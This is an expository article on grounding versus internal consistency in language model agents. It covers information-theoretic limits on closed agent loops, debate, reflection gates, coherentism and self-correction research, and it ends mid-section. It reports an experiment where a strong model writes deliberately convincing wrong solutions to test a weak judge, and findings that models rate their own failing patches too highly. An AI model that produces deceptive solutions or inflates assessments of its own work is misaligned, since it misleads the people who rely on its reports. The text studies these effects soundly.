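# External feedback and grounding in language model agents

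## What grounding means and how it differs from consistency

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps and acts on something outside itself between steps. Agents repair software, search the web, answer customers and manage computer systems. They often work in teams, where one agent plans, another does the work and a third reviews it. Because agents make mistakes, developers have added many methods to reduce them, such as repeated review, debate between agents, document retrieval and running code. Some of these methods give the agents information about the world that they lacked, while others only make the agents' statements more consistent with one another, which does not guarantee that the statements are true.

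### The agent loop

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues divide an agent into a language model and a "harness", which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes its commands to tools and tracks the state of the task. The model's context is all the text it can read at the moment it writes. The model has no other information except what training has left in its weights.

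In each turn of the loop, the model reads the context, which at first holds the developer's instructions and the user's task, and writes an action, such as a command to list a directory. The harness runs the command and adds both the action and the resulting observation, here the list of files, to the context. The loop repeats with this longer context until the model writes a final answer.

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, put the loop in symbols. Let c be the part of the world that matters to the task and that the agent cannot take in whole, such as a codebase or the web, and let aₜ be the action at step t. The observation is

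oₜ = F(aₜ, c)

where F stands for the tool, and the next context is

sₜ₊₁ = Truncate(sₜ ⊕ {aₜ, oₜ})

where ⊕ means appending, and truncation drops the oldest steps once the text outgrows the model's limit. The next action is whatever the model writes on reading sₜ₊₁.

The world, c, appears only in the first equation. Unless the user volunteers information, the agent learns about c during the task only through oₜ, which shows only the part of c that the action queried. For example, an agent that never tries to open a file gets no observation about whether the file opens.

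The rest of the context is text that a person or a model wrote. The model writes its own plans, reasoning and commands. Messages from other agents are also model-written, although they come from outside the agent that receives them and can look much like observations. Summaries fall somewhere between observations and model-written text. Kausik and colleagues tested a harness in which a separate model call reads each raw observation, condenses it into a running list of at most six facts and open questions, and discards the observation. This improved multi-step question answering by up to 11.4%. But the agent now reads a model's account of what the tool returned, and if that account is wrong, nothing left in the context would correct it.

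### A question about backups

Suppose a company asks a team of agents whether its backups work. Somebody changed an encryption key in the spring, and nobody can decrypt any backup made since. But according to the operations manual, the company copies every file to a second site each night, and staff can restore any file within an hour. A planner agent summarizes the manual. A reviewer agent finds that the summary matches the manual and reports that the backups work.

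The manual, the summary and the report agree, but they would read the same if the key had never changed. An agent would have to restore a file and compare it with the original to find out whether the key had changed.

| What the reviewer might read | Where it comes from | Would it differ if the backups were broken? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The user | No |
| The manual | Staff, at some earlier date | Only if somebody had noticed and revised it |
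| The planner's summary | A model that read the manual | No |
| The reviewer's own notes | A model that read all of the above | No |
| A listing of the backup directory | A tool, now | Only if files are missing or empty |
| The result of restoring a file | A tool, now | Yes |

### Consistency, grounding and closed loops

Internal consistency is agreement among the statements of one agent, or of a group of agents, whatever the facts are. A reader can check it without leaving the page. Grounding is access to a signal that depends on the state of the world and not only on the generated text. This is close to the definition that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, use in their analysis of agent teams, where the probability law of the signal has to depend on the environment. For the backups that means

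P(signal | backups work) ≠ P(signal | backups broken).

The restored file meets this condition. The reviewer's report does not, because the reviewer would have written it either way.

A closed loop is a process in which agents receive no information beyond the task and one another's output. If the manual came with the task, the planner and the reviewer form a closed loop, however many drafts they exchange. There are formal limits on what such a loop can learn, but it can still be useful. Chen and colleagues point out that checking text against text works when the text is enough to establish the answer, as a complete proof is. A reviewer who doubts that 391 is prime can multiply 17 by 23 to show that it isn't. No such calculation can settle the question about the backups, however capable the reviewer is.

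Grounding also comes in degrees, and it is always relative to a question. The directory listing is a real observation, but it bears mostly on whether the files exist and much less on whether they open. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a measure of the shortfall, which he calls the observability gap:

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C).

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, in bits, and I(O; C) is the average amount by which the available observations reduce it. If the odds that the backups work are even, the uncertainty is one bit. A restore that always shows correctly whether they work removes the whole bit, so the gap is 0. The reviewer's report removes none of it, so the gap is 1. If the listing always looks normal when the backups work and looks normal half the time when they are broken, it removes about 0.31 bits and leaves a gap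 of 0.69.

An agent can receive feedback and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Chacón Sartori had a language model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explain each change it made. Hardware performance counters supplied the feedback. The changes succeeded 72% of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one run, the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which are failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory. The program got at most 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. When the model tuned the training of a neural network, where the readings are far more direct, 90% of the explanations matched but only 60% of the changes helped.

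The experiment covers only two tasks, and they differ in other ways besides the quality of their readings (the network had twice as many settings to change). Chacón Sartori also did not score coherence separately, reasoning that the required answer format kept every explanation coherent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about why the pattern reversed, but it does give a measured case of coherent explanations that fail to match the readings.

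### Three things that people call grounding

The word "grounding" was used earlier in a debate about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, not just to the people who read them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead to more characters without ever connecting them to objects. This is the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad proposed to solve by tying symbols to sensory representations of objects.

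Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can handle small talk, but when the other islander needs help against a bear, it has nothing useful to offer because it has encountered only the words. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning.

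Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They doubt that the octopus would be found out, because language models readily produce plausible instructions for things they have never perceived. Their main argument concerns reference, the relation by which the word "Paris" picks out the city. They hold that some models have the right causal and historical relations to the world for their internal states to refer to things in it, particularly models whose training included people's ratings of their answers. They consider a body or images neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They do not claim that such models understand language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that if reference is no evidence of understanding, it is unclear what a model gains by it.

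Van Duijn's textbook observes that an agent which deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete", something the octopus never got. But this feedback is mostly text, and it changes the model's weights only if someone later trains on it. In a 2022 survey that the textbook cites, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

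Checking whether a backup worked does not require settling these questions about meaning. A human administrator knows what "backup" means but may not know whether last night's copy is readable. A ten-line script with no understanding of the word would find the fault by restoring a file and comparing it with the original.

Developers also call an answer grounded when a document they supplied supports it. The closest category in Coelho Mollo and Millière's classification is "epistemic grounding", a link between a system's language and the information in a knowledge base. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that looked up symptoms in a store of facts and rules about blood infections. This kind of faithfulness is useful because it stops a model from inventing the contents of the manual. The planner's summary is completely faithful to the manual, but the manual is wrong, and the agents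 that fetched it were in effect trusting its writers.

What the company wants is evidence about the present state of the world, and from here on "grounding" means that and nothing else.

### The isolation objection

Philosophers faced the same problem long before there were language models. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, without a foundation of beliefs that are justified on their own. Most of its modern defenders think coherence makes beliefs reasonable to hold, but not that it makes them true. Erik Olsson sets out the standard objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation inside the system, so it is hard to see why it should be evidence about reality. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs,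 there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. For example, someone could write an equally consistent manual, summary and report for a company whose backups fail.

Laurence BonJour defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), but he admitted that on a pure coherence theory a justified system of beliefs might be "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe" (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*). In response, he gave a special role to beliefs that the believer does not choose or infer, which he called cognitively spontaneous. For example, someone looks at a desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. The cause of this belief lies outside the system, but its justification still comes from other beliefs inside it, namely that the light is good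 and that visual beliefs of this sort are usually true in good light. Under his observation requirement, any system fit for empirical justification must treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as highly reliable.

Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, identified a flaw in the wording of the requirement. It could mean that the believer must believe that some of her beliefs came from observation, or that some of them really did. If believing it is enough, the theory remains coherentist but does not guarantee contact with the world. If the observations must have happened, contact is guaranteed, but the justification now depends partly on something other than relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist. BonJour came to accept the criticism, conceding in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) that a coherentist theory can contain a "semblance" of empirical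 input but cannot ensure that it is more than that, since rival systems can contain their own claims to have observed things.

Haack's distinction applies to agents almost unchanged. Suppose the reviewer's context contains the line "restore test passed". A tool may have printed it after restoring a file, or the planner may have written it because the manual prescribes a monthly restore test and the planner assumed it had been done. The text is the same in both cases, so a model that reads only the text cannot tell where the line came from. A harness can record the source, for instance by keeping tool output separate from messages between agents.

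BonJour had also hoped that agreement could do some of the work by itself, as when several doubtful witnesses independently tell the same story. C. I. Lewis, from whom he took the example, thought that this helps only if each witness has a little credibility to begin with, and in the standard probabilistic treatment Lewis was right. Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. Assume that the reports are independent once the truth about A is fixed, and that neither alone changes the probability of A. Then each report is as likely if A is false as if it is true, the same holds for the pair, and

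P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

If each report has some credibility of its own and the reports are independent, two together are stronger evidence than either alone. Some coherentists reply that these two assumptions misstate their position, or that probability is the wrong framework for it. Either reply would help little in the case of the planner and the reviewer, because both read the same manual and their reports take whatever credibility they have from it. The manual and the two reports therefore count as a single source of evidence.

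## What a closed loop of agents can and cannot learn

A short theorem of information theory implies that the manual and the two reports count as a single source of evidence, and the same holds for any number of agents and rounds. Researchers have recently drawn stronger conclusions about agent teams from this theorem, but some of these conclusions require conditions that real teams often do not meet.

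### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the fact in question, such as whether the backups work, and let C be the text an agent reads. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the average number of bits by which reading C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose the agent computes a message M from C alone, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with Y. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, count the information that C and M jointly carry about Y in two different orders:

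I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The term I(Y; M | C) is the information about Y that the message adds to C. It is zero because the message came from C alone. The last term, I(Y; C | M), is the information about Y that is in C but missing from the message, and it cannot be negative. So I(Y; C) is at least I(Y; M).

The condition that M depends on Y only through C is called the Markov condition, written Y → C → M. In the backup example, the manual does not depend on the key. If the agents have only the manual, I(Y; C) is zero, and every summary, critique and report they derive from the manual also contains no information about the key.

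A new observation escapes the inequality because the agent did not compute it from C. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the value of an observation oₜ, for a model that already has the context sₜ₋₁, as

I(Y; oₜ | sₜ₋₁).

The value of a tool result therefore depends on the information the agent already has. The directory listing, for example, adds nothing for an agent that has just run a reliable restore test. The same paper points out that tool results can also help when reasoning goes wrong without a visible error. A model working alone recovers from such a mistake only if it happens to generate an expression of doubt, but a tool result that contradicts the reasoning can prompt a correction without one.

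### Messages between agents

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to compare one agent with a team. The single agent has the whole context C. In the team, one agent turns C into a message M, and the next has only M to work from. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach from X. Then

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

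An agent with the whole context can do at least as well as one that receives only a message written from that context, because the first agent could always write the message itself, ignore everything else and answer as the receiver would have.

But Pₑ describes an ideal predictor with unlimited computation and perfect attention, and real models often miss facts in long contexts. Tran and Kiela account for this by giving the single agent a degraded copy of the context, C̃. I(Y; C) is still at least I(Y; M), but I(Y; C̃) can be smaller. A team that divides a long document among its members may therefore extract more information from it than a single agent that misses parts of it, although neither can extract more than the document contains.

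They tested this on questions that require chaining several facts together, using four models and five kinds of team with equal budgets of reasoning tokens. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0% correct, against 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for a chain of workers. These gaps are small, so they are better evidence that the teams added nothing than that passing messages did much harm.

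*PACE* (2026) notes that the argument applies only while the token budget is fixed and the single agent's reasoning remains reliable over long contexts. Teams can avoid its conclusion by splitting up the context, or by using outside tools and running code. Splitting the context helps agents use text they already had, whereas running code can produce an observation that was not in C.

### Debate, and showing the evidence again

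In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the inequality to the successive rounds. Let E be the evidence that the agents receive at the start, such as a set of passages about a scientific claim, and let Oᵗ be everything that all the agents write in round t. If each round depends only on the one before, then E → O⁰ → O¹ → … is a Markov chain and

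I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ).

As the debate goes on, the agents' text can lose information about the evidence but cannot gain any.

Shin lists four conditions: the agents share the same weights, they see the evidence only once, each round depends only on the previous round, and the protocol treats all agents alike. The inequality holds without shared weights or equal treatment. Shin accepts that mixing different models would not remove the ceiling, since a second model has no more access to the evidence than the first.

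The theorem covers what all the agents write together, but a single agent can still learn from the others. Suppose three agents each mention a different passage in the first round. After one exchange, each can mention all three, although the group as a whole has gained nothing. A user who reads only one agent's final answer may well benefit from the debate.

Merging different outputs into one, as a vote or a summary does, does not always lose information about the evidence, though Shin holds that it does. When the new round is a function of the old one, the loss is exactly I(E; Oᵗ | Oᵗ⁺¹), the information about the evidence that only the discarded detail carried. The loss is zero if, for example, a summary drops only the agents' greetings.

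Even a large loss of information may not affect the answer. A vote among K options carries at most log₂ K bits, however much evidence the agents started with. For a yes-or-no question, that is one bit, which is enough to give the answer. But the vote discards the agents' reasons, so nobody can check them afterwards. Shin's experiments measure this kind of loss.

A more serious difficulty is that many debates repeat the question to the agents in every round. If the question includes the evidence, each round depends on E directly as well as through the previous round, so the Markov condition fails. Shin acknowledges this in a corollary. A companion theorem shows that information about E cannot fall when each round keeps everything already written and adds material drawn afresh from the evidence.

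Thomas Cover compared data processing inequalities, which hold for systems that evolve without an external memory, to the second law of thermodynamics. In *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, Buscemi (2016) proved the converse, that any system obeying all such inequalities has no external memory. A question that the program repeats in every round is an external memory, so there is no reason to expect a steady loss of information.

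A weaker bound survives. Let D stand for everything the agents received from outside at the start. However often they reread it, whatever they write still depends on the world only through D, so

I(Y; Oᵗ) ≤ I(Y; D) for every round t.

The reviewer can reread the manual and recover a line that the planner's summary dropped. But neither agent can learn from the manual that somebody changed the key. Agents therefore do not necessarily lose evidence when they debate, but they cannot gain any beyond what they were given.

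### Two companies with the same paperwork

Many agent teams also keep a shared memory of lessons from their work, with a gate that filters proposed lessons. Chen and colleagues prove that when the truth of a lesson depends on something outside the text, a gate that reads only the text cannot reliably tell good lessons from bad, however capable it is.

The proof uses two environments that produce identical text. For example, two companies could have the same manual, but only the nightly backups are readable at Company N and only the weekly ones at Company W. The agents never see the result of a restore. In each round they propose one lesson, which favours the nightly backups with probability μ, favours the weekly backups with probability μ, and otherwise makes no difference.

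Let v be a company's error, a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of restore jobs that fail. Accepting a helpful lesson reduces the error to (1 − κ)v. Accepting a harmful one raises it to κ + (1 − κ)v, which is a fraction κ of the way from v to 1. A lesson that favours the nightly copies helps Company N and harms Company W, and a lesson that favours the weekly copies does the reverse.

Now take any gate that reads only text. It may be as intelligent as you like, remember the whole history and make random choices. Run it at both companies with the same random draws. Because the text is identical, the gate accepts the same lessons at both. Let s be the sum of the two errors. Each accepted lesson helps one company, whose error was v, and harms the other, whose error was w, so the new sum is

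(1 − κ)v + κ + (1 − κ)w = κ + (1 − κ)s.

The new sum of the two companies' expected errors is a weighted average of the old sum and 1. If both companies start with the same error e₀ ≤ ½, the sum starts at 2e₀ ≤ 1, so it either stays the same or rises towards 1. After any number of rounds, at least one company's expected error is therefore e₀ or more.

A grounded gate can try a restore before it accepts a lesson. It accepts only the helpful lessons at each company, and after T rounds the expected error at both is

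e₀(1 − κμ)ᵀ.

Take a starting error of 0.3, with κ = 0.5, μ = 0.25 and ten rounds.

| Gate | Expected error at Company N | Expected error at Company W |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Accepts every lesson | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reads text only, accepts "nightly" lessons | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Accepts whatever a restore confirms | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The grounded figure is 0.3 × 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.079. With the gate that accepts only "nightly" lessons, the error at Company W is 1 − 0.7 × 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.816. With the gate that accepts everything, each round changes the expected error from e to 0.75e + 0.125, which gives 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.489 after ten rounds.

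Accepting every lesson is worse than accepting no lessons, even though half of the lessons that matter are helpful, because an error of 0.3 leaves more room for harm than for improvement. Chen and colleagues also give a general formula for ungated reflection. If each round removes a fraction γ of the current error and adds a fixed amount ν, the error converges to ν/γ. Here that limit is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5, and running the team for longer only brings the error closer to it.

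At Company N, the text-only gate that accepts "nightly" lessons does exactly as well as the grounded gate, so testing them only there would show no difference.

The theorem is about the worse of the two companies, so it leaves open whether a text-only gate helps on average. Suppose a fraction p of all companies resemble Company N. By the formulas above, accepting only "nightly" lessons gives a lower average error than accepting nothing when p exceeds 1 − e₀. This threshold is the same for any κ, any μ and any number of rounds, and in the example it is 0.7. If p is 0.9, the average error falls by about half over ten rounds, to about 0.15. But one company in ten ends up with an error of 0.82, and no agent can tell from the text which company that is.

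### What the weights already hold

A gate can exploit such odds only if it knows them, and a language model may have learned them in training. Training data is evidence about the world, and the agents bring it into every closed loop through their weights. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, therefore include background information, B, in the ceiling:

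I(Y; output) ≤ I(Y; D, B).

A closed loop can improve an agent's answers by drawing on B more fully than a single attempt does. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use this to explain why debate and bootstrapping, in which a model learns from its own answers, can raise accuracy without any outside labels. On their account, these methods search, exactly or approximately, for a set of answers that the model finds jointly predictable. They define the coherence of answers a₁, a₂, … as

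χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The answers that score best together need not be the ones that look best individually. The supervision, they argue, comes from pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text.

In a small test, Qiu and colleagues gave a language model with one billion parameters 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Over 40 rounds, the model rewrote some of its answers while reading others as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, averaged over 100 runs in the most successful setting, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems outside the set. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompts, so the loop may only have brought out ability the model already had. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required the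 answer key. In early trials, where the model drew only on its latest answers, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the starting context.

In another of their experiments, a very small model judged solutions to difficult mathematics problems by the much stronger GPT-5, which had written some honestly and others to be wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged each one alone. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did, perhaps because correct solutions share methods while each false one needs its own made-up argument. Comparing solutions provided evidence of their correctness that the small model could not detect in any single solution.

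How far this extends depends on what the model expects. For a version of the method that also uses N correctly labelled examples, Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

Here G grows as the joint probability the model assigns to the true answers falls. The guarantee is therefore strong when the model assigns those answers a high probability, as it often does in school mathematics. In the backup case, it assigns the truth a low probability. Given the manual, the most coherent answer is that the backups work, and a better search for coherence would find that false answer more reliably.

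The guarantee is also only a lower bound on accuracy, and Qiu and colleagues caution that maximising this bound does not make coherence the best method in practice. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) also treats internal consistency as a measurable proxy for quality, but finds that a version built to withstand the worst case cannot in general produce an improvement.

### Extracting information and acquiring it

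Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could get out of a text, and other readers may not be able to extract all of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. Unlimited computation would reveal the enemy's plans, so the messages have high mutual information with those plans, but they are useless to somebody who cannot decrypt them. Decryption creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and computation can increase this kind of information too. Neither result contradicts the original inequality, which applies to mutual information.

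Zenil and colleagues give a simple example. A list of n entries contains a single 1, at an unknown position, and zeros everywhere else. The list as a whole settles where the 1 is. An agent that can inspect only b entries learns, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

An agent inspecting a list of 1,024 entries has extracted 2.8 bits after 256 inspections, 5.5 bits after 512 and the full 10 bits after 1,023. The list stays the same while the agent learns more of what was already in it. Similarly, a closed team can find a contradiction on page 600 that a single reader missed.

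The other way to learn is to acquire evidence that the text never contained. Suppose one appendix to the manual records when each encryption key was in use, and another records which key the restore software holds. A patient reviewer could then work out, without opening any backups, that the recent ones are unreadable. If the manual contains no trace of the change of key, more reading won't reveal the problem, and somebody has to try a restore. A reviewer inside the loop who has found no fault may not know which situation applies, and therefore whether to read more carefully or run a test.

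The impossibility theorem of Chen and colleagues requires two environments in which the same text has opposite consequences, so it does not apply to questions that the text can settle. The conclusion of a valid and complete proof, for example, cannot be true in one environment and false in another. A closed loop can therefore establish new mathematics if it checks the proof correctly, as proof-checking software can. Many practical tasks involve both questions that the text can settle and questions that it cannot. An agent can establish by reasoning that a program sorts any list it receives, but not that the company's server is running the current version.

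### When agreement is evidence of truth

The ceiling leaves open how much agreement between reviewers should raise confidence when each report carries some information. Suppose the backups have a 50% chance of working, and a reviewer gives a favourable report 80% of the time when they work and 40% of the time when they do not. One favourable report raises the probability that they work to 67%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the probability stays at 67%. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, a second favourable report raises it to 72%.

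Agreement between credible reports is therefore some evidence that they are true, even if they are only partly independent. As with the witnesses, the reports still need some credibility and some independence. Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* describes this as an emerging consensus among philosophers who study coherence with probability theory. A well-written novel is not usually true, though it may be more coherent than reality, as Olsson observes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002).

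Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the reports are credible and independent and other things are equal. Olsson reached the same conclusion by a different proof, and found that neither result implies the other.

Part of the difficulty is that "more coherent" can mean several things. One measure divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is:

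P(A and B) / P(A or B).

Another, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed, divides it by the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) / (P(A) P(B)).

Olsson compares two pairs of witnesses to a robbery. Both witnesses in one pair say that Steve did it, and both in the other say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair scores 1, the maximum, on the first measure. If there are ten equally likely suspects, Shogenji's measure gives 10 to the pair that names Steve and 3.3 to the vaguer pair, because agreement on something specific is more striking. But the more coherent pair's claim is less probable when considered apart from the testimony, at 0.1 compared with 0.3 for the vaguer claim.

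Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made a similar point with a detective story, which Olsson retells. A detective has strong evidence against a Mr. Dunnit, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time of the murder. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The detective's beliefs are now more coherent, but they are less likely to all be true, because they include one more claim that could be false. Olsson objects that this compares propositions without regard to whether anyone believes them, when the interesting question is about propositions that somebody actually believes.

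Suppose an agent reads that a restore failed, which contradicts the manual's guarantee that restores succeed. The agent can resolve the contradiction by adding that the test server was down. If it read this in the server's log, it has new evidence, but if it made this up, its account is more consistent but no better supported.

The impossibility results have critics. A review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that his argument assumes the degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported propositions and their combinations. It also doubts that a genuine coherentist can grant that each report is credible by itself. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the theorems have limited significance for epistemology. These disputes are about whether more coherence is better once the sources are credible and independent.

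### Consistent probabilities

When an agent states its beliefs as probabilities, consistency has a precise meaning. Suppose the reviewer assigns a 95% probability to the backups working and 15% to their being broken, and will buy bets at those prices. Somebody could sell it one ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the backups work, and another for 15 cents that pays $1 if they are broken. The reviewer pays $1.10 and gets back $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1920s and 1930s that the way to rule out such losses is to hold probabilities that obey the ordinary rules of probability.

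The reviewer can comply by changing its figures to 90% and 10%. Nobody can then make a Dutch book against it, but the backups are still broken.

De Finetti also showed that, if inaccuracy is measured by squared error, some correction of this kind always improves accuracy, whatever the facts are. For the reviewer's two figures, the total squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.020 if the backups work, and from 1.625 to 1.620 if they are broken. Becoming consistent therefore reduces the error by 0.005 in either case. If the backups are broken, the reviewer would remove the remaining 1.620 by trying to restore a file, finding it unreadable, and changing the figures to 0% and 100%.

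## Reviewing the work again, in the same context or a fresh one

In the smallest closed loop, a single model is asked to check its own finished work and fix any errors. As in any closed loop, the review can at best extract more of what is already in the context and weights. How much it extracts depends on the model, on how the request presents the work, and perhaps on whether the model can still see the conversation in which it did the work.

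### Does asking for a correction help?

As Song recounts in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which a model had corrected itself using only its own feedback.

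Those results are specific to the models and methods of their time. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025) compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets, with results averaged over several models. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and then revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes reflections on its earlier attempt before trying again. Reflexion's inventors designed it to use outside tools, and Tie and colleagues ran it both with and without them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the six datasets where they tried both methods.

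| Dataset | Direct answer | Step by step, no review | Self-Refine, no tools | Reflexion, no tools | Reflexion, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 80.8 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 88.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 63.9 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 67.6 | 89.9 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 48.3 | 68.2 |
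| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 81.8 | 65.0 | 81.4 |

Self-Refine improved on the direct answer in every test without outside help, so the claim that models can never correct themselves no longer holds. Reflexion without its tools lost 10 to 19 points on five of the six datasets.

The most striking gain, on GPQA, is the hardest to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the direct answers scored only 18.6%. Something other than weakness in science must have lowered that baseline, perhaps the form of the answers, and a review could fix that without improving the reasoning. The figures are also a little unreliable, since another method's gain on GPQA is given as 23.24 points in the text and 18.85 in the table. On school mathematics, a single attempt with step-by-step working did as well as Self-Refine.

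Tie and colleagues also found that additional correction helped little with reasoning models, which are further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers suggest that such models already do much of the checking as they write.

### Errors in the model's own turn

When a model leaves an error standing, it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to separate the two. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. Tsui took a question with a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and put the wrong answer either in the model's turn, where the model carried on writing from it, or in the user's message. The words were the same in both conditions. Tsui then defined the blind spot as

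1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

The measure is 0 if the model recovers equally well from errors in the user's turn and in its own, and 1 if it never recovers from an error in its own turn. Across 14 models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5%. On trivial questions, the models reached the right answer 91% of the time when the error came from the user and 50% of the time when it was in their own turn. On school mathematics, the figures were 88% and 18%. The models clearly had the knowledge to correct most of these errors.

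Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most datasets of example answers for training ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that mark a change of course. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from the first cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematics and hardly any of the examples were. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

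"Wait" contains no information about where the error is or what the right answer would be, so the improvement came from knowledge the models already had. But every item in the test contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Other researchers have seen this happen when models self-correct.

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on this test. One 70-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on school mathematics when the error was in its own turn (92%) than when it was in the user's message (89%). The written reasoning of such models does not always show how they recover from an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that planted errors in the written reasoning of R1 models. On school mathematics,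 the final answer was correct in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error remained in the reasoning, and the model explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. A reviewer could therefore find a real mistake in the reasoning and wrongly conclude that the answer was wrong.

The 64.5% figure is easy to over-read because the errors were planted, and Tsui measured whether the models would change course unprompted in the middle of an answer, not whether they could find errors when asked to review it. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and showed them to the same models as a user's text, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error out of the model's own turn helps when the model has the knowledge to correct it, but for their own errors these models usually lacked that knowledge or still couldn't use it.

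### Judging a patch after writing it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied the more usual case, where someone explicitly asks for a judgement. They had models write patches for real software bugs and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers used the test suites that came with the bugs to determine which patches were correct, but the raters did not run the tests. The models gave their rating in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context where the patch was presented as someone's proposal.

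Their measure is the chance that a patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than one that fails. It was 0.99 when the models rated their code in a new context, 0.92 when they did so in a later turn of the conversation in which they wrote it, and 0.89 when they did so in the same response. The drop came mostly from the failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the passing ones.

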